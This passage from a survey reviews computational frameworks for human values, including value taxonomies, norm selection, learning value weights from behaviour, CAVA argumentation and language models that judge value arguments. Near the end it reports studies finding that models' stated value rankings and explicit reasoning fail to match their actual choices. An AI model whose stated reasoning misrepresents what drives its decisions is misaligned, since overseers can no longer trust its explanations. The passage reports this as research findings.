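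On this account, agents reason about goals and priorities but not about values, and only a human can connect a goal with the value behind it. This keeps designers in control of what values mean. It also means that "equality" is still a label, now attached to a goal, and that the agent can measure equality but doesn't understand it in any other sense.

### A taxonomy that ends in measurements

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) defines a value taxonomy as a network that starts from a value's abstract name, branches into more specific interpretations, and ends in *property nodes*, which are conditions that a program can check. Each node can have an importance, which runs from −1 to 1 in the paper's example, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's.

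They illustrate it with uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered any. This didn't suit another community, which supported older people who mostly needed help and were not going to volunteer. Its members understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. The taxonomy has three property nodes:

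- $p_1$: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help.
- $p_2$: her requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose her to help.
- $p_3$: the tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers.

Osman and d'Inverno imagine that $p_2$ came first but turned out to punish people who volunteered and were not chosen, and that $p_1$ was added to fix this. A community adapts the taxonomy to its own context by changing the importance of the nodes. The community supporting older people gives $p_3$ an importance of 0.9 and the other two zero.

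The alignment score multiplies the importance of each property, $I(p)$, by the degree to which the community satisfies it, $sd(p)$, and takes the average over the $n$ properties:

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} I(p) \times sd(p)$$

If $p_1$ has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and $p_3$ has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Osman and d'Inverno have removed $p_2$, which has an importance of zero. They describe removing such nodes as an optional step that makes the taxonomy easier to read, but the removal changes the score. With $p_2$ left in, the same behaviour scores 0.95 / 3, or about 0.32.

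The property nodes let people see what a community means by fairness and find mistakes that a bare label of "fairness" would hide. The published test for $p_1$ requires the ratio of requests to offers to be *greater* than 1, and the degree of satisfaction rises with the ratio. A member who asks ten times and offers once therefore passes easily, while one who offers ten times and asks once gets −0.9. This rewards the behaviour that the mothers wanted to avoid, so the inequality is presumably the wrong way round.

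### From judging actions to judging norms

Serramia and colleagues' earlier methods required a regulator to supply a table showing which norms promote which values. In 2023 they proposed calculating it from judgements about actions. For each value $v$ and action $a$, one number says how praiseworthy it is to do the action, $\alpha_v^+(a)$, and another how praiseworthy it is not to, $\alpha_v^-(a)$. Both run from −1 to 1, and they cannot both be positive or both negative. An obligation to do the action then promotes the value by

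$$\pi(v, \text{obligation}) = \frac{\alpha_v^+(a) - \alpha_v^-(a)}{2}$$

A prohibition gets the same number as an obligation, with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the regulator chooses the fraction.

In the example, agents find rubbish on a path. The society ranks civility above timeliness, so the method gives civility a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. Permissions count in full.

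| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up rubbish in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all visible rubbish | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The norms are incompatible or redundant, so the regulator can adopt only one and chooses the first. If civility had a weight of 6, the totals for the two cleaning rules would be 1.9 and 2, and the stricter rule would win, even though the ranking of the values would be the same. Serramia and colleagues had designed their 2020 method to stop sums from overriding rankings, but here they returned to sums in order to use degrees of promotion.

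They also applied the method to 2017 survey data from Sweden, the Czech Republic and Albania. The candidate norms permitted or prohibited adoption by homosexual couples and divorce, and the values were religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion was the share of respondents who considered religion important, and those respondents' answers determined the judgement of each action under that value. The other respondents' share and answers did the same for permissiveness. The method recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

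Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough without an interpretation of each value. In Sweden, even the group that favoured religion judged the two actions more favourably than the group that favoured permissiveness did in Albania. But this use of the survey seems to make the values redundant, because averaging the groups' answers, weighted by each group's share of the population, gives the average answer of the whole country, which is in effect the result of an opinion poll on each action.

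### Learning values from behaviour

A program can try to infer what people value from what they do, instead of asking them. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split this task in two. Experts first compare pairs of behaviours under one value at a time, and the program learns a scoring function for each value from these comparisons. It then looks for the weights on the values that would make an agent's observed choices the best available.

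They illustrate the model with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is faster and would be chosen under a strict ranking with efficiency first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. Measuring time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores and change the totals to −9.2 and −9.6, so the same weights would favour the city.

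Two simulations tested the program, one with firefighters and one with drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's. Given two randomly chosen behaviours, it predicted which one the agent would prefer with more than 99 per cent accuracy for the firefighters and between 95 and 99.8 per cent for the drivers.

The program did not always find the right weights. For one simulated driver, whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so sustainability and efficiency explain many of the same trips. A system that relied on the learned weights would predict this driver's routes quite well but would wrongly explain them partly by a concern for the environment.

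The simulations were also easier for the program than real life would be, because the agents had fixed weights, understood each value in the same way and consistently acted on them. The program estimated the weights from the agents' actual decision rules, not from a limited record of their trips. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the idea of one value system for everybody by dividing a society into groups and learning a system for each. The groups are rather like Bench-Capon's audiences.

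Osman describes a project that uses human judgements instead of simulated ones. Doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona mark whether an action in a patient's case promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. A program then searches for formulas that reproduce the marks. The marks are treated as evidence of what the doctors mean by each principle, whereas Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agents started their reasoning from the same three marks.

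### CAVA and the garden sprinkler

In 2026 McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *CAVA*, combined a hierarchy of values with argumentation. CAVA stands for Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment. It builds on van der Weide's work and on Gorgias, an argumentation system in which the priorities between arguments depend on the situation. A CAVA model has the following parts:

- *Options* are the choices open to the agent.
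- *Features* are things it can observe or measure, such as how much water it uses. Each option leads to one state of each feature.
- *Values* are abstract. At the top is a root value, which can stand for a single ultimate good or simply for all the values together.
- *Influences* link features to values, and values to more abstract values, until they reach the root. They cannot form loops.
- *Perspectives* are preferences from the standpoint of a particular value. They can compare the states of a feature, or the features and values that influence that value.

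A perspective is a partial order, so it can leave two values unranked. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition also allowed incomplete rankings, but under that definition, two conflicting arguments with unranked values defeat each other. In CAVA, if the root has no perspective, arguments that meet only at the root do not conflict.

An argument consists of an option, a feature that the option affects, and a path of influences from that feature to the root. Two arguments can conflict where their paths meet. One defeats the other if there is a perspective at that point and it does not favour the other argument. McKinlay and colleagues call this an attack, but it takes preferences into account, as defeat does in Bench-Capon's framework. If the paths meet more than once, the program checks the most concrete meeting point first. An argument is acceptable if it defeats every argument that defeats it, whereas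 in Dung's framework other arguments can also defend it.

Their example is a smart sprinkler that can turn on or stay off. It has two values, functioning (keeping the garden watered) and conservation (not wasting water). The example has four arguments.

| | Option | Feature | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On | Whether the garden is watered | Functioning |
| A2 | Off | Whether the garden is watered | Functioning |
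| A3 | On | Water use | Conservation |
| A4 | Off | Water use | Conservation |

CAVA generates an argument for every combination of option and path, even when the argument is hopeless. For example, A2 is an argument for leaving the sprinkler off on a dry day because of the effect on the garden.

In dry weather the root ranks functioning above conservation. A1 defeats A2 because a watered garden is better than a dry one, and A4 defeats A3 because using no water is better than using some. A1 also defeats A4 because functioning ranks higher. Only A1 is acceptable, so the sprinkler turns on.

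A *context* in CAVA is a set of changes to the model together with the conditions that trigger them. When it starts to rain, the rain context changes the model so that the garden ends up watered even if the sprinkler stays off. The root also stops ranking functioning above conservation, but it doesn't rank conservation higher either.

A2 is now as good as A1, because the garden gets watered in both cases. A4 still defeats A3, but nothing defeats A4. The acceptable arguments are therefore A1, A2 and A4. Turning the sprinkler on is *credulously* acceptable, because at least one acceptable argument supports it. Leaving it off is *sceptically* acceptable, which means that it can match every acceptable argument for another option with an acceptable argument along the same path. The sprinkler should stay off, since that satisfies both values. (McKinlay and colleagues write that A1 no longer defeats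 A2. By their printed definition the two defeat each other, but both are acceptable either way.)

The second change is essential. If the rain context altered only the outcome for the garden, functioning would still outrank conservation, and A4 would be defeated. A1 and A2 would remain, and nothing would favor leaving the sprinkler off. A designer has to anticipate this and delete the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's treatment of speed cameras suggests a way to keep the ranking. Both options leave the garden watered, but turning the sprinkler on means overriding an objection about waste, and that objection can break the tie.

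Osman and d'Inverno's contexts only change how important the nodes of a taxonomy are, while CAVA's can also add and remove values and features. When two CAVA contexts conflict, the one with the more specific conditions prevails, so the rain context overrides the default. This rule doesn't help if neither context is more specific. Suppose another context puts functioning first whenever there are new seedlings. If it rains on the seedlings, the seedling context adds that ranking and the rain context removes it, and CAVA has no rule for combining them.

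McKinlay and colleagues tested CAVA only on the sprinkler. They left a software implementation to future work and did not compare CAVA's recommendations with people's judgements.

### Reasons and scores

Osman calls research on value-based explanation underdeveloped and hopes to base it on symbolic models of values. In the uHelp example, a member can break the score of 0.475 down into the contributions of give and take and of the division of labour. But like Sierra and colleagues' measure, the score does not record objections.

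The dry-weather sprinkler can tell its owner that it turned on because the garden needed water and keeping the garden watered outranks saving water. The owner can reply that rain is coming, that this lawn survives without watering, or that she cares more about her water bill. Each reply challenges a different part of the model: an outcome, an influence or a perspective. CAVA uses "explanation" only for the path from a feature to the root, but an owner who asks why the sprinkler did not stay off also needs to know about A4 and why it lost.

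McKinlay and colleagues say that Atkinson and Bench-Capon's work does not emphasise explaining an option by the values it supports. This seems ungenerous, because each argument in that work names the value that justifies the action, and the seventeen critical questions show how to challenge the argument. Neither Osman nor McKinlay and colleagues report testing such explanations with the people who would have to rely on them.

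In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose using argumentation and voting methods to choose between revised norms when the existing ones clash with people's values. They want the procedure to be fair, hard to manipulate and transparent to those affected. Their paper is a research agenda and does not include a working system.

### Language models that write and judge arguments

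A value-based framework needs arguments and value labels for them, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce both. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* evaluates how well models can assign the labels. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to decide whether a given value supports or opposes a scenario, a decision that designers of value-labelled transition systems had to make themselves.

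The complaint about labels resurfaces in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), which criticises the usual practice of labelling isolated texts with values because it misses how values develop over a debate. The study compared AI-written debates with matched human ones, using a list of ten basic values and tracking how each side's mix of values changed from turn to turn. The AI debates expressed at least as many of the values as the human debates, but distributed them differently across turns and sides.

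*ARGUS* (2026) comes closer to Perelman. Its program uses a language model to write down the audience's beliefs and values before it plans an argument. It beat strong competitors on three benchmarks and changed the stance of simulated audiences, but those audiences were also language models, playing sceptical readers. Perelman wanted a speaker's picture of the audience to match real people. There is some reason to doubt that it does here, because Shahid et al. (2025) cite evidence that people tend to value direct, logical arguments as constructive, while language models favour polite, indirect ones.

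Using a model as the judge can also cause problems in training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models that learned moral argument in a tournament they judged themselves. The dilemmas came from novels such as *Les Misérables*, and a logic program checked that nobody could fulfil all the duties in a dilemma at once, which ruled out easy compromises. The training could make the models more consistent without improving their moral judgement. A value-based framework has a similar limitation, since it can consistently apply a bad ranking of values.

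### Does a model's stated ranking predict its choices?

If a language model could report how it ranks values, a designer could put that ranking into a framework and predict what the model would do. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) tested this with 16 values. It obtained a stated ranking by asking the model which value was more important in every pair, and a revealed ranking from the model's choices in dilemmas about risky situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the method of asking affects the difference between the two rankings, explains how the 3,000 dilemmas are scored. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one. The wins and losses produce ratings like those of chess players.

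| Model | Correlation of stated and revealed rankings | Consistency of stated ranking | Consistency of revealed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.115 | 0.629 | 0.692 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.318 | 0.550 | 0.762 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but first in their choices. The results show that the stated rankings were no use for predicting the choices of these two models, which are now old. With only 16 values, though, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the results don't show that the models do the opposite of what they say. The revealed rankings were also more consistent across types of situation than the stated rankings were across wordings of the question, although the two measures aren't exactly comparable.

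A revealed ranking has its own weakness, because an action usually serves several values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma is deciding whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to six values, including honesty, courage and love, while silence is linked to three, including privacy. A model may recommend disclosure only because of honesty, but its choice counts in favour of all six values. Privacy could likewise rank first partly because of the values that accompany it.

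Designers can also tell a model which value to put first. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas involving four pairs of values. Without guidance, the models tended to put truth above loyalty, the community above the individual and the long term above the short term. Explicit guidelines about which value to prefer changed their choices more effectively than examples did.

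Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that the gap between models' statements and their behaviour persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly about their values. They use "pseudo-deliberation" to mean reasoning that looks principled but does not match the behaviour. In a value-based framework, by contrast, the stated arguments and ranking determine the verdict. A designer could have a language model draft the arguments and their value labels, then use a framework to determine which arguments to accept. The explanation would then match the decision, but people would still need to check the labels.
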